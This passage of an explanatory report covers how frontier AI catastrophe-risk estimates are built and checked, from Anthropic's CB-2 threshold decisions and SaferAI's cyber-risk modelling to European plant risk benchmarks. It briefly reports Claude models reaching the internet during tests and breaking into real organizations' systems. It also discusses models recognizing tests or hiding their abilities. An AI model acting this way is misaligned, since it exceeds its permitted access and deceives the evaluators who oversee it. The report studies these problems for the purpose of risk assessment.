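A separate exercise produced some contrary evidence. Five teams used the model to plan how to protect a crop from an engineered disease. Two teams included specialists in plant disease, and three had general microbiologists. The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but the graders couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. Anthropic accepts that the generalists largely overcame their lack of expertise in this exercise. A different panel could have judged that the model came fairly close to replacing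 a specialist.

An outside group's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* reached the same conclusion as Anthropic about CB-2 but criticized the process. The group noted that the decision may have depended on fewer than ten experts and that Anthropic had disclosed no independent assessment of chemical and biological risk. It also estimated that the people who set the human baseline on the RNA task had two to ten times the model's resources, so the model's score may be too low.

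Whether a score crosses a threshold also depends on how the threshold is worded. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, Anthropic rewrote CB-2 in May 2026. The old wording referred to helping "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". Anthropic calls the change a clarification, but the new standard, replacing a world-leading specialist, sounds harder to meet than helping a team that already has experts. The same scores might have crossed the threshold under one wording and not the other.

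Anthropic reached the same verdict on Mythos 5.2 in November. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with the decision but asked what higher number would have triggered the threshold. Without an answer, an auditor could reproduce every score in the table and still not know whether Anthropic had applied its threshold correctly.

### Varied tests, margins and evidence from use

After the Volkswagen case, the EPA told carmakers that it was adding checks to find software that detects emissions tests, according to Vehicle Service Pros' *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen* (2015). AI testers can also vary their tests and keep them secret. Both of the CB-2 tests in the table use unpublished data from the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics, so Anthropic is confident that the answers were not in the model's training data. Secrecy works well against leaked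 answers and narrow practice, but less well against a model recognizing that it is being tested, because an unfamiliar test can still look like a test. Emissions inspectors can check a car's test results by driving it on the road, but nobody can safely check a model's results by letting it help with a real biological weapon.

A safety margin makes the exact score less important. Anthropic had not shown that Claude Opus 4 would help novices make weapons, but it turned on its ASL-3 protections because it could no longer confidently rule that out. It likewise gave Mythos 5.1 stronger biological safeguards than it had given weaker models, despite its finding on CB-2. A wider margin can mean stricter filters, which block more harmless requests, and somebody has to decide how wide it should be. A margin also offers little protection against a model that hides most of its ability.

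Incidents can reveal problems that no score would. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that Claude models had reached the internet during tests and broken into three organizations' real systems. After disclosures of this kind, Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". An absence of incidents is much less informative. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) uses the example of self-driving cars: fewer reported crashes don't show that one system is safer than another unless somebody has established how the count relates to safety.

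Companies can also monitor how people use their models. In September, Anthropic described five cases in which researchers had used Claude for biological work that could aid weapons development, according to Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*. Anthropic banned accounts and strengthened its safeguards. Such cases are evidence about who is trying to misuse a model, which no capability test measures. But a company's monitors can miss misuse on its own services, and they don't cover downloaded models. Much of the evidence is in customers' private conversations, so outsiders usually have to accept the company's account.

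## How is a catastrophe risk estimate built, and which parts can be checked?

For deliberate misuse, an analyst usually estimates harm with this formula:

expected yearly harm = number of actors × attempts per actor per year × probability that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

The analyst estimates expected harm with and without AI and subtracts to get the harm that AI adds. Because the factors multiply, modest changes compound. If a model raised each of the four by 20%, expected harm would slightly more than double (1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2 = 2.07).

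SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, published a worked example of such an estimate in December 2025. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out the method, and Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied it to nine kinds of cyberattack. It has six steps:

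1. Choose the scenarios. Combining types of attacker, target and method gives hundreds of possibilities, which the analysts cut to nine, from amateur phishing to espionage by a state. They favour attacks with a track record, so they largely leave out any that only AI would make possible.
2. Break each scenario into the four factors, and split the probability of success into stages taken from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' tactics.
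3. Estimate every factor for a world without AI, using police records, security companies' surveys and past cases.
4. Choose benchmarks that indicate how much an AI model could help.
5. Ask experts how each factor would change if attackers had a model that could solve benchmark tasks up to a given difficulty.
6. Combine the answers in a computer simulation that carries the experts' uncertainty through to the total.

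### Where the baseline comes from

The published worksheet for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies, contains the following estimates for a world without AI.

| Factor | Most likely value | 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups making this kind of attack | 10 | 1 to 40 |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 75 to 500 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 6.4% | A separate range for each stage |
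| Ransom, averaged over all successful attacks | $165,000 | $50,000 to $400,000 |
| Victim's recovery cost | $650,000 | $300,000 to $1.5 million |

Ransom and recovery together cost about $0.8 million per successful attack. Expected harm is therefore 10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million, or about $102 million a year.

Anyone can repeat that multiplication, so it is more useful to check the inputs. To get 10 groups, Murray and colleagues assumed that 700 affiliates (criminals who rent ransomware from a supplier) operate worldwide and that about 200 of them are skilled teams of ten. They kept the 40% that attack companies of this size, then the 40% of those that both steal and encrypt data, and finally the 29% of those that break in through a software flaw. The second 40% comes from a single source, and they concede that the true share is unclear.

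The success rate is also a product. An attacker has to get through nine stages that can fail, from breaking in to encrypting the files, with chances of success ranging from 50% to 90%. If each chance were a tenth higher (55% instead of 50%, for example), the overall chance would be 15% instead of 6.4%.

Some of the inputs appear to conflict. Two hundred attempts at a 6.4% success rate gives a group about 13 successful attacks a year, but the worksheet cites records that suggest three or four successes per person, which would be 30 to 40 for a team of ten. Some of those records may count a whole team as one affiliate, which would explain the gap. Murray and colleagues made a similar check by scaling their ransom figures up to all affiliates. They got about $600 million a year, reasonably close to the $813 million in payments that the analytics company Chainalysis recorded for 2024. The scaling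 depends on their guess that about 3,000 people do this work, so the match is only mildly reassuring.

Expert review can catch some errors. Murray and colleagues tested a reviewer by secretly replacing three of twelve probabilities, along with the reasons for them, and he objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test involved only one person and could show only that he noticed values his colleagues already thought were wrong.

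### Adding AI to the calculation

The benchmarks were Cybench, a set of 40 hacking-contest puzzles, and BountyBench, which uses real software flaws that companies had paid people to find. Each factor depended on one of the two, which was sometimes a poor match. Murray and colleagues used Cybench to estimate how often victims would pay a ransom, reasoning that its cryptography puzzles give some indication of the quality of the encryption. They acknowledge that neither benchmark is ideal for this.

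They also had to turn each model's results into a single level of difficulty. The best system they found on BountyBench had solved five tasks, which they ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st in difficulty out of 47. These ranks add up to 113. The ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, and including 15 would exceed 113, so they treated the system as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks. It had solved two of those 14, plus three harder ones. A second team could reproduce the benchmark score but get a different risk estimate by choosing another conversion.

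Murray and colleagues then approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, nine of whom agreed to take part. The panel used a version of the Delphi method, in which experts estimate separately, discuss their reasons and then estimate again. For each of ten factors at each of five levels of difficulty, every expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. That made 50 sets of estimates per round for one scenario.

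The panel covered only the ransomware scenario in the table. For the other eight, Murray and colleagues replaced the panel with Claude Sonnet 4.5, prompted to answer as five different professionals, such as a malware analyst and a network defence specialist. One human expert looked through the answers for implausible values.

The simulation then ran many thousands of rounds. Each round picked one expert at random, drew a value for every factor from that expert's ranges, and multiplied the values together. Taking all the values from the same expert matters because someone who doubts that AI helps criminals will probably give low answers throughout.

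### What SaferAI found

In seven of the nine scenarios, the best models of October 2025 raised expected harm above the baseline, with the largest rise in amateur phishing. Expected harm fell for state espionage and ransomware against large companies, but these two falls may not be real. The simulated experts thought that AI tools could hinder skilled attackers, but they also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had. Cutting off the high end of a lopsided range lowers its average even if nothing about the attack has changed.

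No single factor explained the increases across all the scenarios. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest factor, partly because more attacks attract more police attention.

The nine human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the size of the losses, than about probabilities. This is partly because a probability can't exceed 100%, while the number of attackers has no such limit. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable. One expert gave a figure three times lower than the baseline, apparently without noticing it, and another gave the same answer at every level of difficulty.

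On the one scenario that both human and simulated experts assessed, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their quantities were as much as 70% lower. These differences multiplied, so the human panel's estimate of the increase in total harm was sometimes more than ten times the simulated one. Since the other eight scenarios used only simulated experts, the published results may be too low.

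A regulator might still find simulated experts attractive, because anyone with the same prompts and model version could rerun them. Their estimates also varied less than the human experts' did. But all five were the same model with different instructions, so their agreement may reflect a shared bias. Murray and colleagues report that in an earlier test, the simulated estimates aligned closely with those of one of two groups of human experts, which suggests that the choice of human panel also matters.

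For the ransomware scenario with AI, the simulated experts' 90% range for yearly harm was $8.8 million to $1.75 billion, a 200-fold spread. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. They suggest using the estimates to compare risks and to find where experts disagree, and both uses seem reasonable.

The numbers are also out of date. They are for attackers using models that solved about half of Cybench, whereas in the British institute's tests described earlier, GPT-6.2 Astra compromised a hardened network on every run. The estimates for a model that solves the hardest tasks SaferAI used may be a better guide to late 2026. These estimates were even higher, and the human experts were less certain about them.

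### An epidemic started by one person

In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, published by GovAI, Righetti (2025) built a similar model for a much rarer event, in which an individual or a group of up to five makes a virus and starts an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people. The report describes what would happen if AI passed two tests. In the first, a randomized trial would have to find that access to AI let an additional 10% of people with science and engineering degrees make a virus as complex as influenza. In the second, an expert panel would have to judge AI-assisted attack plans satisfactory.

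Righetti estimates that, without added safeguards, this would raise the yearly chance of such an epidemic from 0.15% to about 1.0%. Most of the increase comes from the number of people who could do it, which rises from 89,000 to 981,000. Righetti also assumes that some of them would become more likely to try. The chance that a released virus causes an epidemic stays at about 20%, because AI does not affect that step in this scenario.

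Six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with an outstanding record in forecasting contests) reviewed the report and gave their own estimates.

| Estimate | Righetti | Median of the 11 reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance without AI help | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 0.1% (0.01% to 1%) |
| Yearly chance with AI help | 1.0% (0.15% to 13%) | 0.6% (0.1% to 3.3%) |
| Expected deaths per year without AI help | 2,000 (146 to 35,000) | 2,000 (100 to 68,000) |
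| Expected deaths per year with AI help | 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000) | 8,000 (550 to 250,000) |

The medians are close, but the reviewers could see Righetti's analysis, so their agreement is weaker support than agreement between separate teams working from scratch would have been. Engineers have compared separate teams' estimates for industrial plants and found much less agreement. Righetti notes that experts on nuclear terrorism and on laboratory accidents have reached vastly different conclusions even with similar models.

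Close medians can also fall on opposite sides of a limit. Righetti values the 12,000 added deaths at roughly $100 billion a year. At the same rate, the reviewers' 6,000 come to about $50 billion. If a regulator set the limit at $75 billion, the obligation would apply under Righetti's estimate but not under the reviewers', even though each estimate is well inside the other's uncertainty range.

The condition about science graduates is one of the few inputs that a trial could test directly. The laboratory trial of mid-2025 models described earlier was too small to do so conclusively. Its results were consistent with a success rate of up to about 17% with AI, against 6.6% without, so it could not quite rule out a rise of ten percentage points even for those older models. A larger trial could, though its volunteers would be working on a harmless imitation of the task.

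### How errors multiply

Suppose an analyst estimates expected harm at $100 million a year and knows each of the four factors to within a factor of 3 either way. If the errors are independent, they will partly cancel. On a logarithmic scale, the combined size of equal errors grows with the square root of their number, so four together are √4, or 2, times as large as one. Doubling an error on that scale squares the factor, so the product is uncertain by a factor of 3², or 9, in either direction. The expected harm could be anywhere from $11 million to $900 million a year.

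If the errors all go the same way, none cancel and the factor is 3⁴, or 81, so the range runs from about $1.2 million to $8.1 billion. In either case, a company could defend an estimate below a $300 million limit, and a critic could defend one above it.

Errors are probably correlated to some extent. If AI makes attacks succeed more often than the analyst expected, crime becomes more profitable, so more people will take it up and each will try more often. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their calculation leaves out this link between success and the number of attackers.

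An error that multiplies the harm estimates with and without AI by the same factor, such as counting three times too many criminal groups in both, doesn't change the ratio between them. "This model would double the harm" can therefore be a sounder claim than "this model would add $100 million". But most proposed risk thresholds are in deaths, dollars or yearly probabilities, and estimates in those units still contain the baseline error.

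### The evidence for each factor

The number of attackers is mostly hidden. For cybercrime, researchers depend on police seizures and leaks. Much of SaferAI's count is based on LockBit, a ransomware service with about 190 affiliates that police disrupted in 2024. For biological attacks, anyone can count the people with relevant degrees, but it is harder to estimate how many of them want to kill strangers. Righetti estimates about 0.3 per million per year among biologists with laboratory doctorates, and a much lower rate among other people. Intelligence services and police know of plots that never became public, and even those with no chance of success are evidence of intent. An official with security clearance could compare those files with an analyst's assumption and report whether it was too low, without publishing any case.

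The number of attempts depends on what counts as one. Murray and colleagues found a source that reported 493 million ransomware attempts in 2022. Divided among the 3,000 affiliates in their estimate, that would be about 500 a day each, so it presumably includes every automated scan or email. They count an attempt only once someone tries to exploit a particular weak system, and they estimated 200 a year per affiliate by weighing three rough calculations, which gave 150, 350 and 400. Victims and security companies hold better data, but victims often keep attacks quiet and can't report the ones they failed to notice. Compulsory reporting of both failed and successful attacks would help a good deal, as would the contents of seized criminal servers.

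The probability of success is the part of the estimate that outsiders can best test. They can run uplift trials like those described earlier, for example on a simulated network, and repeat them for each stage of an attack. A company and its critics could agree on the design beforehand. The trials can't cover the most serious attackers, because nobody can recruit a state's best hackers. For biology, experts whose views the Federation of American Scientists (2026) reported also pointed to uncertain data, variation between environments and tacit knowledge, the hands-on skill that people rarely write down. These problems make it hard to set a credible baseline for measuring AI's effect.

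Trials also work only for models that already exist. To estimate the effect of a future model, SaferAI infers real-world success from benchmark scores, and Murray and colleagues acknowledge that no objectively verifiable data connects the two. The capability score currently enters the risk estimate through expert opinion.

Insurers and victims can measure harm per success from their records of what successful attacks cost them. Public surveys are a poor substitute. In one survey that Murray and colleagues used, the average ransom was about four times the figure from another company. A regulator that could pool insurers' claims would resolve most of that discrepancy.

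Rare, enormous losses are harder to estimate from past cases. Suppose 99 attacks cost $0.5 million each and the hundredth costs $100 million. The true average is about $1.5 million, but an analyst who has seen only the first 99 will estimate $0.5 million. Both SaferAI papers warn that their method probably handles such extremes badly. In Righetti's model, deaths from an epidemic range from 100,000 to 10 million. Natural outbreaks offer some guidance, but there is no record of deliberate ones that could narrow the range.

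Neither SaferAI's estimates nor Righetti's main ones account for the company's safeguards. SaferAI assumes that attackers have full use of the model, because determined users have generally found ways around the restrictions. A company that wants its filters counted would have to multiply the estimate by the chance that an attacker gets past them. Much of the evidence for that chance is in the company's own logs and test results, but outside testers can also attack the filters. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) forecasts both the risk and the effect of safeguards.

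### What a quiet history can show

If nobody has ever started an epidemic on purpose, that limits how high the risk can have been, as Murray and colleagues point out for biological attacks. It doesn't prove that the low estimates are right. Suppose reliable records covered 50 years and contained no such epidemic. We could then say with 95% confidence that the yearly chance over that period was below about 6%, which would be evidence against an estimate of 10%.

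Years without a catastrophe barely test lower estimates, as with the quiet decade in the earlier example. Fifty quiet years would happen 61% of the time if the yearly chance were 1.0%, 93% of the time if it were 0.15%, and 99.9% of the time if it were 0.0015%. A company that publishes a very low estimate can therefore expect many years in which events don't contradict it, whether or not the estimate is right.

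Most of those years also came before capable AI, so they are evidence only about the baseline risk. Three years without a catastrophe with a new generation of models would rule out only annual risks above about 63%.

A forecast can be just as hard to judge when the probability is high. In a 2005 survey that Righetti cites, experts put the chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack within five years at 50%. That estimate would have been compatible with either outcome. Only a long series of such forecasts could show whether the forecasters were accurate, and no such series exists for catastrophes.

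A method can be tested more often on common harms than on rare ones. Murray and colleagues say that if SaferAI's approach predicted a tenfold rise in ransomware losses and the yearly totals stayed flat, the model would need a review. Smaller effects would be hard to detect. In one industry survey, the average ransom payment fell from $2 million in 2024 to $1 million in 2025, so other changes could easily hide a 30% increase due to AI. Accurate predictions about ransomware would also be little evidence that the method can estimate how many biologists want to start an epidemic, or how many people would die if one of them did.

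## How far apart do expert teams land when they assess the same plant?

Since the 1980s, European research bodies have repeatedly given several expert teams the same information about one nuclear or chemical plant and compared the risks they calculated. In the most fully reported exercise, on an ammonia store, the teams estimated how often each of eleven accidents would happen. The highest estimate for a given accident was typically about 150 times the lowest, and for one accident it was 25,000 times the lowest. After the teams adopted shared assumptions, the highest was still typically about 44 times the lowest. Most of these accidents involved ordinary pipes and tanks, for which engineers have long records of failures.

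### Fault trees and event trees

The teams mostly used probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), which chemical engineers usually call quantitative risk assessment. It calculates how often accidents will happen by analyzing the chains of smaller events that lead to them, and it relies on two kinds of diagram.

A fault tree starts from an unwanted outcome and works backwards to the failures that could cause it. Suppose a reactor loses its emergency cooling water only if two pumps both fail, and each pump fails 1% of the times it is needed. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail 1% × 1% of the time, or once in every 10,000 times they are needed.

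An event tree starts with an initial failure and branches at each safeguard or circumstance. If a pipe bursts once in 1,000 years, the shut-off valve sticks one time in 100, and the wind blows towards nearby houses one time in five, a toxic cloud will reach the houses about once in 500,000 years.

This multiplication gives the wrong answer if a single cause can produce several failures, which engineers call common-cause failure. If 5% of pump failures come from something that disables both pumps, such as the same faulty repair, the reactor will lose its cooling water about six times as often as the simple calculation suggests. Engineers rarely have enough data to measure that share, so they have to estimate it using their judgment.

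### The nuclear exercises of the 1980s

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre at Ispra, Italy, ran four exercises on nuclear plants, covering system reliability, common-cause failure, human reliability and event sequences (Poucet, 1991, *Insights from the benchmark exercises and impact on methodological development*).

*Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) reports that in the system reliability exercise, each team's own error range was significantly narrower than the range of best estimates across the teams. For example, one team might say that a system would fail between once in 1,000 and once in 3,000 demands, while another team's best estimate was once in 10,000. A regulator who saw only the first team's work would underestimate the uncertainty.

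In the common-cause exercise, ten teams analysed the auxiliary feedwater system of Germany's Grohnde reactor (*European benchmark exercise on common cause failure analysis*, 1987). One participant's report, *Benchmark exercise of the European Community on common cause failure* (1986), describes two errors that analysts can make when they take data from a system with a different number of backups, both of which lead to extremely pessimistic estimates. The Joint Research Centre's *1987 Programme Progress Report Industrial Hazards* (1988) attributes much of the spread in the system reliability and common-cause exercises to different assumptions, subjective judgement and procedures that the analysts had left implicit. Two decades later, *Nordic/German Working Group on Common cause Failure analysis* (2007), from Sweden's then nuclear regulator, SKI, again found that the result depended heavily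 on how analysts interpreted the data.

The human reliability exercise is the best evidence from this series on how much shared assumptions help. *Issues in Benchmarking Human Reliability Analysis Methods* (Boring, Hendrickson and colleagues, 2008) describes it in detail. Fifteen teams from eleven countries estimated how often staff at a German reactor would make mistakes during routine tests and maintenance, in three phases with less freedom each time.

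In the first phase, each team used its own methods and divided the work into such different steps that nobody could usefully compare their answers. The coordinators then named two mistakes to assess, failing to notice a faulty valve and leaving vent valves open after a test, and told every team to use mainly the same two methods. The estimates still varied widely. In the last phase, the coordinators supplied the whole analysis of one mistake except the final probabilities. The estimates moved closer together but still differed considerably, because teams took the probabilities from different tables of the same method or different rows of the same table.

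The two methods often gave similar answers, but some of this agreement was weaker than it looked because several teams had used figures from one method to calibrate the other. The teams that broke the work into the finest detail also tended to overlook the most important mistakes.

A separate task dealt with an emergency in which the reactor had lost its outside power supply. The operators had 40 minutes to work out what to do before the water in the steam generators fell to a critical level. The coordinators let the teams use any method for this task, and the teams again differed considerably in how they broke it down and in the probabilities they calculated.

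The event-sequence exercise combined these techniques by following a complete accident sequence at a European pressurised water reactor. According to CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, its purpose was to agree on common procedures.

### Comparing predictions with what people did

None of this established which team was right. Boring and colleagues point out that the human reliability exercise had no data on real operators to compare with the estimates, and they describe two smaller studies that did.

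In the larger one, Barry Kirwan gave 30 analysts descriptions of 30 human errors, nearly all with error rates known from real plants or simulators. Each analyst used one of three methods. On average, 72% of the estimates were within a factor of 10 of the true rate, and about 77% of the analysts gave estimates that correlated significantly with the true rates. That is respectable for frequent, routine errors, but the study didn't cover the harder problem of diagnosing an accident. The analysts also judged their own accuracy poorly, and were overconfident about as often as underconfident.

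Bernhard Zimolong measured mistakes by 48 people running a simulated factory under 12 sets of conditions. Their overall error rate was 2.9%. One method predicted 3.7%, and another predicted 1.6% or 2.4%, depending on a setting. But when judges ranked the 12 conditions by difficulty, their ranking correlated only weakly with the actual one (0.38, where 1 would be perfect). The judges were not experts in human reliability, so the result may not apply to professionals, but it shows that people can estimate an average error rate fairly well without knowing which conditions are worst.

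An international study later made a similar comparison with professional nuclear crews at the Halden research simulator in Norway. According to the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, analysts using different methods predicted how crews would perform particular actions during simulated accidents, and an independent group compared the predictions with what the crews did. Researchers can run this kind of check because a crew can face a simulated emergency many times, but they can't test a whole catastrophe estimate this way.

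### Seven teams and one ammonia store

The Joint Research Centre moved on to chemical plants in the late 1980s, when 11 teams assessed an ammonia store. Four started by listing every plausible break in a pipe or component, and most of the others started by asking how the process could go wrong. The results differed considerably, even among teams that used the same approach.

The ASSURANCE project ran a similar comparison between 1998 and 2001 with another ammonia store and seven teams, including a British regulator, consultancies and research institutes. The plant had a refrigerated tank for 15,000 tonnes of liquid ammonia, ten smaller pressurised tanks, a pipeline, and places for ships and trucks to unload. A large leak could send a toxic cloud over nearby homes. The teams received the same documents, visited the plant together once and shared the answers to their questions.

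Six teams calculated how often each accident would happen, while the seventh only counted how many independent failures would be needed to cause it. The table gives the lowest and highest calculated frequencies, as Lauridsen and colleagues report them. A frequency of 10⁻⁷ a year means once in ten million years.

| Accident | Own assumptions (per year) | Highest ÷ lowest | Shared assumptions (per year) | Highest ÷ lowest |
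|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck's unloading arm breaks or disconnects | 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ to 3.7 × 10⁻³ | 25,000 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ to 2.1 × 10⁻³ | 14,000 |
| 10-inch pipe ruptures | 2.0 × 10⁻⁸ to 4.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 20,000 | 8.0 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 6 |
| 4-inch pipe from a pressurised tank ruptures | 3.4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 6,800 | 3.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 44 |
| Ship's unloading arm breaks or disconnects | 4.1 × 10⁻⁶ to 5.8 × 10⁻³ | 1,400 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ to 8.0 × 10⁻³ | 620 |
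| Ship's tank ruptures | 2.3 × 10⁻⁷ to 5.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 250 | 2.3 × 10⁻⁷ to 5.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 250 |
| Truck's tank ruptures | 1.5 × 10⁻⁹ to 2.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 150 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁹ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 3,100 |
| 20-inch pipe ruptures | 8.7 × 10⁻⁷ to 9.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 100 | 4.0 × 10⁻⁷ to 6.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 15 |
| Refrigerated tank ruptures | 1.0 × 10⁻⁸ to 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 100 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁸ to 5.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 50 |
| 8-inch feed pipe leaks badly | 5.0 × 10⁻⁶ to 2.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 42 | 1.8 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 26 |
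| Pressurised tank ruptures | 5.0 × 10⁻⁷ to 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 26 | 4.0 × 10⁻⁷ to 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 33 |
| 4-inch pipe to the fertiliser plant breaks | 5.9 × 10⁻⁵ to 7.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 12 | 7.3 × 10⁻⁷ to 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 19 |

When each team used its own assumptions, one expected the truck's unloading arm to fail about once in 270 years and another about once in 6.7 million years. Shared assumptions narrowed the gap for seven of the eleven accidents and widened it for three. Lauridsen and colleagues describe the remaining gaps as mostly 10-fold to 100-fold, except for the truck's unloading arm. But in their figures, the gaps for the ship's unloading arm and for the ship's and truck's tanks are also well outside that range.

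### Why the frequencies differed

Most of the disagreement about the 10-inch pipe was over facts. The teams counted between 10 and 900 metres of pipe. Some assumed it was in use all year, while one assumed 20 hours a year. Several started from the same failure rate, one rupture a year for every 10 million metres. At that rate, 900 metres in constant use would rupture about once in 11,000 years, but 100 metres in use for 20 hours a year would rupture about once in 44 million years.

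The coordinators then told every team to assume 10 metres of pipe in use for 8,000 hours a year, and the gap fell from 20,000-fold to 6-fold. They also fixed the number of deliveries by ship and truck and the number of tanks in use. The teams had disagreed about these details partly because they had little contact with the plant's staff and partly because the accident descriptions were ambiguous, so much of the original spread was avoidable.

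The choice of data was harder to settle. Teams took failure rates from different databases, and sometimes different rates from the same database. Some counted valves and flanges as part of a pipe, and some adjusted the rates for vibration and corrosion. They also considered different causes of failure, such as excess pressure or an external impact.

Estimates for the truck's unloading arm had several of these problems. One team split the accident into four possible causes: the arm breaks, the truck moves off by accident, a flange is defective, or someone connects the flanges badly. General failure data existed only for a broken arm, so the team had to guess how likely the other three were. Those guesses made up most of its total estimate, which was hundreds of times higher than any other team's.

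Without that team's estimate, the others would be within a factor of 40 of one another. Lauridsen and colleagues call that estimate exceptionally pessimistic, and it may have been. But the team had considered ways for the arm to fail that a general figure for broken arms might not cover. Nobody compared its estimate with accident records, so we can't tell whether this thoroughness made it more accurate.

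Teams also disagreed about how far the ammonia would spread. Some took "catastrophic rupture" of the refrigerated tank to mean the instant release of its whole contents. Others assumed that the outer concrete wall would hold the liquid, and one assumed that 40% of the roof would fail. For the ship's tank, teams disagreed because too little was known about how much ammonia evaporates after spilling on water, and their estimates ranged from 8% to 60%. In calm night-time conditions, their estimates of how far a lethal concentration would reach ranged from 65 metres to 10 kilometres.

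Lauridsen and colleagues concluded that engineers understood the physics well, with a few exceptions such as spills on water. They thought the largest source of uncertainty was probably how analysts defined the accidents and simplified the inputs. They called this "operational" uncertainty, to distinguish it from uncertainty about things nobody knows.

### The effect on planning decisions

Planners use these estimates to decide how close to a plant people may live. Under the Dutch rules of the time, a new plant's risk of killing someone who stayed at a given spot day and night had to be below one in a million a year. For existing plants, the limit was one in 100,000. Analysts draw a contour around the plant where the risk equals the limit. Five of the teams produced contours that could be compared.

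One team put the average radius of the one-in-a-million contour at 820 metres and another put it at 1,676 metres, so the larger zone covered about four times as much land. For the one-in-100,000 contour, the radius ranged from 125 to 1,310 metres, about a 110-fold difference in area. A planner could have allowed or refused a housing estate 1 kilometre from the plant depending on which team she hired.

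French planners used the distance within which a particular accident would be lethal, without considering how likely the accident was. This avoided disagreements about frequency, but the teams still disagreed about consequences. For a ruptured pressurised tank, they put the edge of the lethal zone anywhere from 570 to 3,800 metres away. Changing the team could affect the result more than switching between the Dutch and French approaches.

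Large disagreements did not always change the decision. The Dutch also limited how often an accident could kill many people at once. At a frequency of once in 100,000 years, the limit was 10 deaths. The teams' estimates ranged from 20 to 2,000, so all of them found the plant unacceptable. The plant was so far over the limit partly because the coordinators had invented a denser population around it to bring out differences between teams. A rough estimate can be good enough when the true risk is far from the threshold, but cases near the threshold are harder to decide.

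### Agreement on which accidents were most likely

The six teams that calculated accident frequencies agreed much more closely on the ranking of the accidents than on the frequencies themselves. Using their own assumptions, all six rated a ruptured truck tank the least likely of the eleven accidents, and four rated failure of the ship's unloading arm the most likely.

The seventh team, which counted how many independent failures each accident would take, ranked the truck tank accident among the most likely. An accident that needs only one failure looks likely under that method, even if the failure almost never happens. So the agreement depended on the teams using the same general approach.

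The agreement on the order also weakened when the teams revised their figures. Under the shared assumptions, the highest estimate for the truck tank was above every team's estimate for the 8-inch feed pipe, so at least one team no longer considered the truck tank the least likely. The teams may also have agreed originally partly because they used the same databases, which would make their agreement weaker evidence that the order was correct.

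An exercise on nuclear piping supports the same conclusion. The Joint Research Centre's *RISMET Project* describes how more than 20 organizations compared ways of choosing which pipes to inspect at Ringhals 4, a Swedish reactor. The methods that used risk estimates ranked the pipes slightly differently, but the differences had little effect on the plant's risk. These methods also identified important pipe sections that methods without a risk assessment missed. Risk estimates can evidently help engineers decide which pipes to inspect first, even when estimates of how often the pipes will fail differ.

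### A new technology and a computer comparison

Frontier AI has a much shorter history than ammonia storage, so an exercise on hydrogen refuelling stations may be a closer comparison. In *Benchmark Exercise on Risk Assessment Methods*, Ham, Marangon and colleagues describe how nine organizations assessed an imaginary station surrounded by homes, shops and a school. At the time, engineers still had important gaps in their knowledge of how hydrogen leaks spread and ignite.

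Two groups used a risk matrix, a grid that combines likelihood and severity and colours the result. One group put more than 20 accidents in the red zone. The other put every accident in the green zone, which meant the station needed no further safety measures. The groups had divided the scales of their grids differently, so part of the disagreement was only about labels. But if a regulator had made "red" the trigger for an obligation, the first group's matrix would have triggered it and the second group's would not.

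The organizations also disagreed about basic quantities, such as the chance that leaking hydrogen would not ignite, which they put at anywhere from zero to 85%. Ham and colleagues then had several of them model the same four leaks. For a leak inside the compressor building, they broadly agreed on how fast the gas would escape, but their estimates of the explosion pressure ranged from 0.2 to 12 bar. The organization with the low estimate assumed the walls would give way early and release the pressure, while those with high estimates probably assumed the walls would hold.

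The OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency recently tested how much teams' results differ when they all start with the same radioactive release, as Dang, Roewekamp and Bareith (2026) summarize in *OECD/NEA Working Group on Risk Assessment (WGRISK)*. Six organizations from five countries each used their own computer program to model an imaginary one-hour release of three radioactive substances over flat ground. They used the same 12 weather conditions and calculated the effects at the same 14 distances, from 183 metres to 100 kilometres.

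The programs agreed well on how the plume would spread in unstable air, and less well in stable air. They also largely agreed on the two main sources of radiation dose. Estimates of the dose from eating contaminated food varied most, because each program uses different assumptions about the food chain. Estimates of health risk also varied widely, because they combined all the earlier differences with different national assumptions about how harmful a dose is.

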